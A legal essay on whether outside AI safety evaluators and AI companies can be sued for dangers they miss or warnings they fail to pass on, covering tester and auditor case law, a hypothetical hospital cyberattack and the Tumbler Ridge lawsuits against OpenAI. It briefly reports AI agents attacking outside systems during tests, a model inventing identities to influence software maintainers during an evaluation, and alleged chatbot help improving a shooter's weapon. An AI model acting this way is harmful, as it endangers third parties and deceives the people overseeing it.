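No court appears to have ruled on whether an outside AI evaluator is liable to the victims of a danger it missed, and no such lawsuit against an evaluator of leading models is publicly known. Claimants have sued the developers instead. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, citing incidents in which AI agents had attacked outside computer systems. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names no evaluator as a defendant. Courts have allowed some claims against developers to proceed. Fathom, which writes on AI governance, reports that a judge let a mother's negligence claim go forward against Character Technologies, whose chatbot she blames for her son's suicide.

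The closest filed case concerns data security. After a breach at Mercor, whose contractors help to train AI models, some of those contractors sued. One suit, which ComplianceHub.wiki lists as *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corp.*, also names Delve Technologies. Newsham's *Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach* describes Delve as a security audit firm. Delve had already faced accusations about its compliance reports. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, it replied that its templates were only starting points and that customers were responsible for finalising their own material. An AI evaluator could similarly argue that the client made the safety claim and the evaluator only helped.

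Evaluators could also face claims over accidents during their own tests. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security-testing company, ran the test environments linked to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed. If a badly contained test damages a stranger's computers, the tester has helped to cause the damage directly. An evaluator that only misses a danger has not directly harmed anyone, so a claimant must first explain why the evaluator owed strangers a duty of care. The best guide to that question is the law on product testers, auditors and ship surveyors.

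### Testers who take on the protection of others

A hospital patient harmed by an AI model has no contract with the firm that tested it. For a long time, the lack of a contract would have defeated the patient's lawsuit, but American courts dropped the contract requirement for dangerous products during the twentieth century, beginning with a 1916 decision against the carmaker Buick. The main legal basis for suing a tester is now section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that most states follow on this point.

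Section 324A applies to anyone who takes on a service for someone else, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third person. If carelessness in the work leads to physical harm, the third person can sue, but only if one of three further conditions holds:

- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the tester had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third person;
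- the client or the third person relied on the work.

A nonprofit evaluator that charges no fee is therefore not safe for that reason alone.

The leading case on product testers is *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967). Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire in a Virginia apartment building in 1963 when a fire extinguisher exploded and injured him. He sued the manufacturer and Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the nonprofit that had tested the product and let it carry a UL label. Judge Steel of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware could find no earlier decision on a testing company's liability to a stranger. He applied section 324A and held that UL would be liable if Hempstead proved that it had carelessly approved a dangerous design and that the design caused his injury.

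The decision only sent the case to trial. Steel assumed for the sake of argument that UL had been careless, and he was predicting what Virginia's own courts would decide. He also reasoned too quickly about the increase in risk. He compared a careless approval with a careful one, and on that comparison every careless test increases the risk. The better comparison is with no test at all. UL might have lost on that comparison too, because the county's fire code let officials treat a UL listing as proof that an extinguisher was suitable, and without the listing this one might never have been installed in the building.

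In *Artiglio v. Corning Inc* (1998), the Supreme Court of California held that Dow Chemical owed no duty to women who said silicone breast implants had injured them. Dow Chemical had studied the toxicity of silicones for Dow Corning, a company it half owned, mostly in the 1940s and 1950s. Surgeons first used silicone breast implants in 1962. The court reasoned that, at the time of the research, harm to these patients was too remote for Dow Chemical to recognise its work as necessary for their protection. Dow Chemical had never tested the implants themselves, and Dow Corning had its own medical scientists from 1964.

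Justice Mosk dissented, arguing that Dow Chemical could have foreseen harm to implant patients as a group because a doctor had reported a silicone implant, an artificial urethra, as early as 1950. He also thought that remoteness was a question of causation, which a jury normally decides. A federal court had been more receptive to claims against Dow Chemical in *In Re Silicone Gel Prod. Liability Litigation* (1995), noting that in 1970, six years after sales began, the only toxicology tests of the implant fluid in Dow Corning's library were Dow Chemical's. Even if the majority was right about silicone, its reasoning offers little help to an AI evaluator that tests a particular model a few weeks before its release.

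*Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003) is more favorable to evaluators. Raymond Dekens repaired small appliances for more than 35 years and died of a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued Underwriters Laboratories (UL) for certifying appliances that contained asbestos. The California Court of Appeal dismissed the claim because UL had tested the appliances for fire, electric shock and sharp edges, and had never undertaken to test for cancer. UL had told Congress in 1979 that it used a disclaimer for hazards it could not assess, including toxicity. Under this rule, an evaluator that tested a model only for cyberattacks would not be liable for missing its ability to help make a biological virus.

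The duty can continue after the test. The California Court of Appeal also discussed a 1994 case about a plumbing association that published a directory of approved products. The association learned that one company's plastic pipe might not meet its standards, and its own tests later proved that the pipe did not. It removed the pipe from the directory 14 months after the first report, because the manufacturer had not paid its inspection fees. Meanwhile, a builder had put the pipe into an apartment complex. The court let the claim go to trial. An AI evaluator that discovers a serious mistake in a published report and doesn't correct or withdraw the report would be in a similar position.

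### Careless statements

A claimant can also argue that the report itself was carelessly false. Under section 311 of the Restatement, someone who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when the recipient reasonably acts on it. This includes harm to other people if the speaker should have expected the recipient's action to endanger them. The Supreme Court of California has accepted section 311 as the test for careless statements that risk physical harm.

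In 1997 that court applied the rule to schools that had written glowing references for an administrator despite complaints of sexual misconduct. His next employer relied on the references, and a pupil there said he had assaulted her. She could sue the schools that wrote the references, although she had never seen them. The court would not have held the schools liable if they had simply declined to write. An evaluator that tells a developer a model is harmless seems to be in a similar position to those schools, with anyone the model later harms in the position of the pupil.

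In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal, slipped on her kitchen floor and was badly hurt. She said the magazine had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. The California Court of Appeal let her sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation because it had taken money for an endorsement meant to persuade people to buy. The publisher objected that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion, but the court replied that a body claiming special knowledge can be liable for its opinions too. That reasoning would also apply to an AI evaluator's expert judgment.

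The court refused to go further and make the publisher liable without fault. The magazine had claimed at most to have examined samples, so it should not have to pay for a single pair with a manufacturing defect. The same court held in *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987) that printing an advertisement does not amount to endorsing the product.

Financial losses are much harder to recover, because thousands of investors may read one report. In the classic American case, *Ultramares* (1931), accountants certified the balance sheet of an insolvent rubber importer, and a lender that relied on it lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, of New York's highest court, rejected the lender's negligence claim because he feared that one mistake could expose accountants to claims of unlimited size from an unlimited number of people. The lender could still sue for fraud.

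Section 552 of the Restatement is somewhat more generous, protecting a limited group of people whom the speaker intends to guide with the information, or knows that the client intends to guide. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a case about chicken certified as humanely raised. The buyer could not use section 311 because she had suffered no physical injury, so she had to rely on section 552, which covers a narrower group of claimants. An investor who lost money after reading an evaluator's report online would probably fail in the same way, but a bank might succeed if the evaluator had prepared the report for it.

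English law reached a similar position through two decisions of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. In *Hedley Byrne* (1963), an advertising agency lost about £17,000 after a bank carelessly vouched for one of its own customers. The judges accepted that a skilled adviser who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to someone who relies on it. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its opinion "without responsibility". In *Caparo* (1990), a company took over another after reading accounts that allegedly showed a profit when the target had made a loss. The judges held that the auditors owed it no duty as a buyer, because Parliament required the audit to help shareholders supervise the management, not to guide takeovers.

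### Ships, aircraft and breast implants

*Caparo* also gave English judges a general test for new duties. The harm must be foreseeable, the parties must be closely enough connected, and imposing a duty must be fair, just and reasonable. The last requirement was especially important in a case about a ship called the *Nicholas H*, which developed a crack in its hull in 1986 while carrying metals to Europe. A surveyor for its classification society, a body that certifies whether ships meet technical standards, first called for permanent repairs and then accepted temporary ones. The ship sank within days.

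The cargo's owners recovered part of their loss from the shipowner, whose liability was capped, and sued the society for the rest. In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless but still rejected the claim. The judges said that international rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and that suing the society would upset that division. They added that the society was a nonprofit working for safety at sea and might become defensive if it feared lawsuits.

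Nonprofit AI evaluators would cite that last argument. But no international rules divide the losses from AI between developers and victims, and the cargo owners had lost only property. A hospital patient's case would be closer to *Perrett v. Collins*, decided three years later, in which the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as airworthy owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed.

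A scandal over breast implants produced opposite results in two countries. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone. It had hired a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, as its notified body, an organisation that checks whether products meet European rules before they go on sale. In the case that followed, described in *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a patient argued that unannounced inspections or a check of PIP's invoices would have exposed the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that the certifier had no general duty to do either. It accepted that the certifier's duties existed to protect patients, but left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages.

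Germany's highest civil court then cleared TÜV because the company had been entitled to trust PIP's documents. French courts found TÜV liable for issuing certificates without enough care. The French view seems to fit the purpose of certification better, since a certifier that believes whatever the manufacturer tells it gives patients very little protection. The German view is fairer to a certifier that followed the rules. European rules now require unannounced visits, and the German court has since accepted that patients may have a claim in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), depending on the facts.

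### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a developer asks a nonprofit evaluator to test whether a new model can break into computer networks. The evaluator reports "no significant cyber capability". The developer releases the model, and three months later a criminal uses it to get into a hospital's network and lock the medical records. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, and a patient dies on the longer journey. The hospital loses $20 million. The patient's family and the hospital sue the evaluator in an American court.

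The family would base the duty on sections 324A and 311. The evaluator took on a safety test, and a test for cyberattacks exists only to protect the people whom attackers might harm. It tested this model for this danger, so it could get little help from *Artiglio* or *Dekens*. Its best argument is that *Hempstead* concerned somebody standing next to the product, whereas a model on the internet can harm almost anyone, so the evaluator could be liable to almost anyone, as Cardozo feared accountants would be. A court could meet that concern by limiting the duty to physical injury. The duty is arguable, but no American court is bound to recognise it.

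To prove breach, the family must show more than that the attack worked. Suppose the evaluator gave the model one hour at each of 30 practice networks and it broke into none of them. Other evaluators later allow a day at each, and it breaks into 12. If competent evaluators at the time of the original test normally allowed a day, one hour was careless. If nobody had settled on a suitable length, the evaluator has a fair defence. That defence would be much weaker if the evaluator's own logs recorded that the model was still making progress when time ran out in nine of the tests. The evaluator's claim of "no significant cyber capability" would also count against it, because the test showed only that the model broke into none of the 30 networks when given one hour at each.

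Courts will struggle to decide what competence requires of an AI evaluator. Langenbucher notes that financial auditors apply terms with settled meanings, whereas people often disagree about the concepts AI assessors use and set the benchmarks only afterwards. If an evaluator publishes its methods before a test, a judge can at least compare its work with those methods instead of relying only on hindsight.

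Causation is probably the weakest part of the family's case. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the developer would have acted on an accurate report, a 70 per cent chance that its safeguards would then have stopped this attacker, and an 80 per cent chance that the patient would have lived if the hospital had been working normally. Each step is more likely than not, but multiplying the three probabilities gives about 45 per cent. The family has to show that carelessness more likely than not caused the death, so it would lose if the court combined the probabilities, but it might win if the court considered each step separately.

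The evaluator would also blame the criminal. A deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation, but generally not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Here, the evaluator had agreed to test for misuse by criminals. A stronger defense would be to show that another available model would have helped the attacker just as much.

The death is physical harm, which sections 324A and 311 both cover. Damaged equipment might also count as physical harm, but most of the hospital's $20 million loss is lost income and recovery costs, which it would have to claim under section 552. That claim would be weak because the evaluator never meant to guide the hospital. The family of the person who died could therefore win compensation while the hospital got nothing, despite its much larger financial loss.

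### How the answer changes with the facts

Keeping the report private would protect the evaluator only partly. Section 324A is satisfied if the client relied on the work, and the client, the developer, read the report and released the model. Publication adds more people who may rely on it. If the evaluator issued a public certificate and the hospital bought the model because of it, the hospital would be more like the shopper in *Hanberry*. The evaluator would also have to defend every word of the certificate. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, notes that eight American states sued OpenAI in October over what it had said about its product's safety, not over the danger of the product itself.

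A statute could help either side. If a law required the test in order to protect the public, the family would have good evidence of whom the evaluator was supposed to protect. Section 552 also widens the range of people who may be able to sue when there is a public duty to give information. But *Caparo* shows that judges may read a statute's purpose narrowly. If a law listed the tests an evaluator must run, skipping one would be hard to excuse, but running them all would be a strong defence, as it was for TÜV in Germany.

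The EU's AI Act does not fully settle whether outside assessors are liable for dangers they miss. It provides for assessors called notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, but requires an outside assessment only in narrow cases, such as certain biometric systems. Notified bodies must carry liability insurance, which Langenbucher thinks is more likely meant to cover claims by the company that hired them than claims by injured strangers. The EU's reformed product liability rules now cover software, but they apply to manufacturers and not to assessors. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025, so someone harmed by a danger that an assessor missed would have to rely on national law, which the PIP patients found unpredictable.

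An evaluator can protect itself by stating what it did not test. If the report had said that the evaluator saw only an early version of the model and did not examine attacks lasting more than an hour, the family could hardly argue that the evaluator had vouched for later versions or longer attacks. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, for example, says that nobody should regard METR as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on them consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements.

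A limit of this kind describes the work, and courts tend to respect it. A clause saying that the evaluator accepts no responsibility is less reliable. A disclaimer defeated the claim in *Hedley Byrne*, but the loss there was financial and the agency had received the disclaimer with the advice. The patient's family never agreed to anything, and English law does not let a business exclude liability for deaths it carelessly causes. The court in *Hanberry* likewise refused to treat the seal's promise of a refund as a limit on a claim for personal injury.

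Even a careful statement of limits may not reach the public. Langenbucher expects people to read an AI certificate as approval of the whole product, even when the assessor examined only one question. Evaluators can object when a developer advertises "we found no evidence in these tests" as "independently tested and safe". An evaluator that saw the advertisement and kept quiet would find it harder to rely on the caveats in its report.

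Finally, the family's claim fails, however careless the test was, if the developer would have released the model whatever the report said. The best evidence of this would be the developer's own records, for example showing that it fixed the launch date before the test began or ignored an earlier warning. A published policy requiring the developer to hold back any model that passes a certain threshold would help the family. It would make it much easier to prove that an accurate report would have stopped the release, so evaluators are most exposed to liability when they work for the developers most likely to act on their findings.

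### Claims by the developer

The family would probably sue the developer too, since it built the model and has more money. If the developer had to pay, it might try to recover some of the cost from the evaluator. Their contract gives the evaluator a duty to the developer, but the developer would still have to prove that the evaluator failed to do the work as agreed and that the failure caused the loss.

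Judges may doubt that a small fee buys protection against an enormous loss. In 1993, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a cruise company's $264 million claim against the society that had charged $85,000 to certify its ship, which sank after hitting a rock. The court said the certificate did not guarantee to the shipowner that its own ship was safe. A developer knows even more about its model than a shipowner knows about a hull, so judges would be just as sceptical if it claimed that a few outside testers had misled it. The claim would fail more clearly if the developer had refused to give the evaluator time or information that would have revealed the danger.

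The parties can settle most of this in advance, by capping the evaluator's liability or having the developer promise to cover claims by outsiders. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) describes negotiating the agreements behind METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. A cap would not bind outsiders such as the patient's family, so the developer's promise to pay their claims would protect the evaluator better, as long as the developer could still afford to pay after a disaster.

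### Government testers

If the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the model, the family would have to sue the United States and overcome the discretionary function exception. Two Supreme Court cases about safety approvals suggest how courts would apply that exception. In *Varig Airlines* (1984), families and the airline sued over a fire in an aircraft's lavatory that had killed more than 120 people. They blamed the federal aviation agency for certifying the aircraft without inspecting it properly. The court barred the claims because the agency had decided to spot-check manufacturers' work, and choosing how to use a limited number of inspectors was a matter of policy.

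The other case, *Berkovitz* (1988), is the source of the first part of the modern test for the exception. A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family said that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the regulations required. The court let the claim proceed because officials had no choice about following the regulations. An American institute that gave a model one hour per network instead of a day would therefore probably be immune, though it might not be if a binding rule required a day. Few such rules exist while testing remains largely voluntary.

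British law gives the AI Security Institute less protection in principle. Since 1947, people have been able to sue the government for its employees' carelessness much as they could sue a private employer. In practice, the family would struggle to show that the institute owed them a duty, because English courts seldom hold a public body liable for failing to protect someone from a criminal unless it took on responsibility for that person or created the danger. The institute faces more legal risk when it runs the test itself. EDRM reports that during one of the institute's evaluations, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real people who maintain open-source software. The institute said that the attempts failed and that it found no harm. If they had caused harm, a claimant could have argued that the institute created the danger.

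In Germany, victims of a private tester's mistake must sometimes claim against the state instead of the tester. This applies when a TÜV company carries out compulsory car inspections, because it is then exercising public authority. When it certifies products, as in the PIP case, it acts as a private contractor and is responsible for its own mistakes. Langenbucher adds that claims against the German state are hard to win, since the victim must have no other way to recover the loss and the official duty must exist specifically to protect people like the victim.

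### Assessing the party that pays

Unlike volcanologists, AI evaluators depend on the companies whose models they assess. Developers decide which evaluators to invite, often pay them, and can decline to invite them back. A claimant could use this to explain why an evaluator softened its conclusions. Langenbucher observes that a new firm with little reputation to lose may find it rational to please its clients, and that an established one may be tempted to do so if it also sells them consulting. Refusing a fee removes only part of the problem, because the evaluator still needs the developer to give it access to the models.

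A developer's control over access also affects how a court would judge an evaluator's work. Japan's volcanologists had too few working instruments on Mount Ontake, but nobody was deceiving them, whereas PIP deceived its certifier. A developer could likewise deceive an evaluator by giving it a weaker version of a model or leaving out the worst internal test results. German judges would probably excuse an evaluator that had reasonably trusted the material it received, while French judges might ask why it had not checked. METR could use its right to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions to show a court that it had not silently accepted the limits.

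Unlike a mayor facing an earthquake, a developer can also remove the danger on its own, by deciding not to release the model. This makes a good warning more valuable and a missing one easier to connect to the harm. With a volcano, by contrast, a hiker may ignore a raised alert level, and closing the mountain takes time.

The same power lets the developer change the model after the test. In *Hempstead*, UL argued that the extinguisher's design was sound and that the manufacturer had joined the metal parts badly. An evaluator could make a similar argument if the developer had trained the model further or removed a safeguard before the attack. The argument would be weaker if the evaluator knew training was continuing but reported on the model as though it were finished.

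## Could a lab's safety team, or the lab itself, be liable for a warning not passed on?

A company's own staff can watch how people use a model every day, while an outside evaluator may see it for only a few weeks. Staff sometimes learn that a user may be about to hurt someone. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits for not telling the police about such a user before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The cases are at an early stage, and no court appears to have decided whether an AI company must report a dangerous user.

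### The shooting and the lawsuits

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. She opened another and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen other people, and killed herself.

| Filed in 2026 | Claimants | Court | Main claims |
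|---|---|---|---|
| March | Parents of Maya Gebala, an injured 12-year-old | Supreme Court of British Columbia | OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack |
| April | Seven victims or their families, Gebala among them | Federal court, San Francisco | Negligent failure to tell police, a defective product, aiding and abetting |
| 2 September | 30 people who were at the school | Same | Much the same, plus claims about who overruled the safety team |
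| 21 September | Province of British Columbia | Same | Negligent failure to tell police, inadequate safeguards |

The April and September suits name both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports a total of 37 claims after the 2 September filings. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

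### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered alerting the police and did not. This is the most damaging fact against the company, and OpenAI admits it. In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted them. OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the shooting.

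The claimants allege that an automated system flagged the first account for planning gun violence, that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the company's leaders refused. The September complaints add that the decision lay with the public relations side of the company, under its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, who is not a defendant.

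Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes a reply from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, said the investigators report to Kwon himself, and denied that public relations played any role. In the quoted reply, he does not directly address whether the investigators recommended a referral, which matters more to the case than who rejected it.

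The claimants also allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model involved, to accept and elaborate on violent thoughts instead of challenging them. *Mother Jones*, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had praised the shooter's 3D-printed ammunition device and advised her on improving it.

The chat logs may soon settle some of this. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep them all sealed and ordered them released on 8 December, except for passages on making weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. The police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it.

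Corley's order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable. The company has asked her to dismiss the suits, and no ruling had been reported by early December. It argues, among other things, that the cases belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes a motion in which the company says the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment and gun regulation. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, responds that the decision not to report was made in the United States.

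The choice of country could change the outcome considerably. Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978, and Canadian juries rarely hear such cases. Altman's letter might also count differently, because British Columbia's Apology Act prevents a court from treating an apology as an admission of fault, and the American federal rules of evidence have no equivalent. But Altman did not concede in the letter that the law required OpenAI to call the police. He admitted only that it had not called them, which nobody disputes.

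OpenAI also argues that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, likewise sees the cases as an attempt to regulate speech. This may be a serious defence to the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter. It is much weaker against the claim that OpenAI's managers failed to pass on a warning, because that claim would be the same if the shooter had typed her plans into a program that never replied.

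### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

American law generally does not require anyone to warn a stranger of danger, even when a warning would be easy. A man who overhears a murder plot in a bar has no legal duty to warn the intended victim. Exceptions apply when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, as a jailer has with a prisoner or a hotel with its guests.

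The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Moore's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

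Her parents sued, and the Supreme Court of California let them proceed against the therapists and the university. It held that a therapist who knows, or by the standards of the profession should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

The court soon narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had said he would kill some young child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. The court held that the county had no duty to warn, because the boy had threatened nobody in particular and a warning to a whole neighbourhood would have done little good. A California statute now limits a therapist's duty to cases where the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

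*Thompson* is a problem for the Tumbler Ridge claimants because a plan to attack "a school" may identify no victim. A plan to attack the only secondary school in a small town comes close to identifying one, and the logs may show which kind of plan it was. But part of the reasoning in *Thompson* does not fit the case, because the claimants wanted OpenAI to make one call to the police, not to warn every parent in British Columbia. The police could have acted without knowing which students were in danger.

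### Does knowledge or control create a duty?

An AI company is like a therapist in that people tell it things they tell nobody else, but it differs in most other respects. A therapist has a licence, a manageable number of patients and professional standards for judging how dangerous they are, and can sometimes have a patient confined. OpenAI could close an account, but the shooter returned to the service under a new one. Such limited control is weak evidence of a special relationship.

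Knowing about a danger has not usually been enough for liability either. A woman sued the owner of Model Mayhem, a networking website for models, after two men used the site to lure her to a fake audition, where they raped her. She said the company already knew about the men and should have warned her. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the statute protecting websites from liability for their users' posts did not bar her claim, but it did not decide whether the company had owed her a warning.

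California courts now use a two-step test for duty, set out in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). A claimant must first show a special relationship or some other recognised source of duty. The court then considers whether policy concerns, such as the burden on defendants, justify limiting that duty. The claimants suggest two other sources of duty.

Section 324A of the Restatement, which also governs product testers, is one possible basis for liability. OpenAI arguably undertook to protect the public by choosing to monitor for violence and saying publicly that it notifies police of any "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But the claimants would also have to meet one of the section's further conditions, such as reliance, and nobody in Tumbler Ridge is known to have taken fewer precautions because of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could also argue from its published policy that it breached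 no duty, because in June, eight months before the attack, its staff could have thought a threat credible but not imminent.

ChatGPT itself is the better source of a duty. The rule that a bystander need not help does not protect someone who contributed to the danger. If the logs show that the chatbot helped the shooter improve her weapons, OpenAI would be more like a gun shop assistant who helped the plotter choose a rifle than like the man in the bar.

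If the cases move to Canada, the claimants might find the law on omissions a little more favourable. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a party owed no duty to road users injured by a drunken guest. But it said a duty to act can arise in other situations, including when a defendant runs a business that carries an implied responsibility to the public. Canadian judges have applied that idea to bars that serve customers too much alcohol. A court could extend it to a company whose product, the claimants allege, encouraged a violent user.

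OpenAI is disputing the same principle in Florida, where a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers her reply. The argument that OpenAI could not have known is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where the company had found the account alarming enough to ban.

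### Privacy and false reports

The case against a duty to report is that most people who type violent things into a chatbot are harmless. They may be writing a thriller or describing a fantasy that frightens them. A report could bring armed police to someone who needed a doctor, and users afraid of being reported would stop confiding in the chatbot.

Psychiatrists made similar objections to *Tarasoff*, and there is some evidence that they were right. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws imposing a mandatory duty to warn had increased homicides by about 5 per cent, possibly because patients hid their intentions or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The states differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot prove that the laws caused the increase, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

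The seriousness of the problem depends on when the duty would begin. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and a thousand of them are planning an attack. An automated filter catches 900 of the thousand but also flags one innocent user in 10,000, or about 100,000 people. If the company had to report everyone the filter flagged, fewer than one report in a hundred would concern a real attacker. Now suppose the duty began only after trained staff had read the flagged chats, clearing 99 per cent of the innocent users and keeping 810 of the 900 attackers. The police would then receive about 1,800 names, nearly half of them real attackers.

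A duty to report every automated flag would therefore be unworkable, but a duty to report only threats that trained staff have judged credible might be workable. The Tumbler Ridge claimants allege that trained staff had made that judgment. Privacy law is a weak objection to reporting such a threat. Even if the American statute on stored messages covers ChatGPT, which Corley said OpenAI had not shown, it lets providers tell American authorities about an emergency that threatens someone's life, and those authorities could have told the RCMP. Canada's federal privacy law also has an emergency exception.

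But a duty that depends on what staff have concluded gives a company a reason to employ fewer reviewers. A company that never reviewed its flagged chats would be legally safer, like the American aviation forecasters who never identified the turbulence. *Tarasoff* partly avoids this problem by also covering what a competent therapist should have known. For now, courts would find it hard to apply that standard to AI companies, because nobody has agreed what a competent reviewer of chat logs should notice. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants legislators to require reports instead, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). A statute could set the reporting threshold in advance and protect companies that report in good faith. American law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they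 find, but not to search for it.

### Would a call have prevented the deaths?

*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes British Columbia's complaint: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." A claimant has to prove more than that a warning could have prevented the harm. In *Tarasoff*, the police received a professional's warning, met the man and released him.

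The claimants will have to show what Canadian officers would probably have done in June 2025 with a report from an American company about a teenager's chats. The officers might have visited her home, removed any guns or arranged a psychiatric assessment. They might also have found no grounds to act. Any action they did take would have had to remain effective until February. OpenAI's remarks about local policing and gun regulation suggest that it will blame other people's decisions in those eight months. The long interval also helps the claimants, because the police would have had far more time to act than the two days that the district court found too short in the Mount Ontake families' case.

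### Who would pay

If the claimants win, OpenAI will pay nearly all of the damages. An employer is liable for the carelessness of employees doing their jobs, even when the employer did nothing wrong. This applies whether an investigator closed the file too soon or an executive overruled the investigator. California also requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their work.

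Employees can be personally liable for harm they cause at work. For example, an investigator who ran over a pedestrian while driving to a meeting would be liable to the pedestrian. But an investigator owes the duty to review accounts properly to the company, and breaching it does not by itself create liability to a stranger. The Tumbler Ridge investigators have an even stronger defence, because the claimants themselves say they recommended calling the police. An investigator who saw a credible threat and told nobody would have a weaker defence, but claimants would seldom find it worthwhile to sue an individual employee when the company can pay.

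Senior managers are more exposed because they decide whether to pass on a warning. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman in a housing complex put up outdoor lights after a burglary. The association's directors knew about the crime but ordered her to take the lights down, and an intruder attacked her on the first night without them. The California Supreme Court held that directors could be personally liable for their own part in such a decision. A claimant would use this case against an executive who knew of a specific threat and personally stopped the report, but it is of little use against one who merely ran the company.

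Staff face the greatest personal risk if they lie. American prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, formerly Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, with deceiving the aviation regulator about flight-control software that contributed to two crashes. A jury acquitted him in 2022, but he had faced years in prison, and no senior Boeing executive stood trial. A safety employee who signs a misleading report for a regulator could also be prosecuted. Florida has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the university shooting but has not announced charges against any OpenAI employee.

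### Internal warnings as evidence

A safety team's warning can become the strongest evidence against its own company. In a US federal court, a claimant can use what an employee wrote about a matter within the employee's job as though the company had written it. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, a written recommendation to call the police would be strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable and that a competent person at the time would have reported it. Hindsight usually makes both points hard for a court to judge.

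Such a document can also increase the damages. California allows punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim, for conduct that includes a conscious disregard of other people's safety. A company has to pay them only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in, authorised or ratified the conduct. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), the September complaints accuse OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn, and one alleges that Altman "ratified" it. These rules probably explain that wording. If investigators had overlooked the account, the claimants might still recover compensation, but they would be unlikely to get punitive damages.

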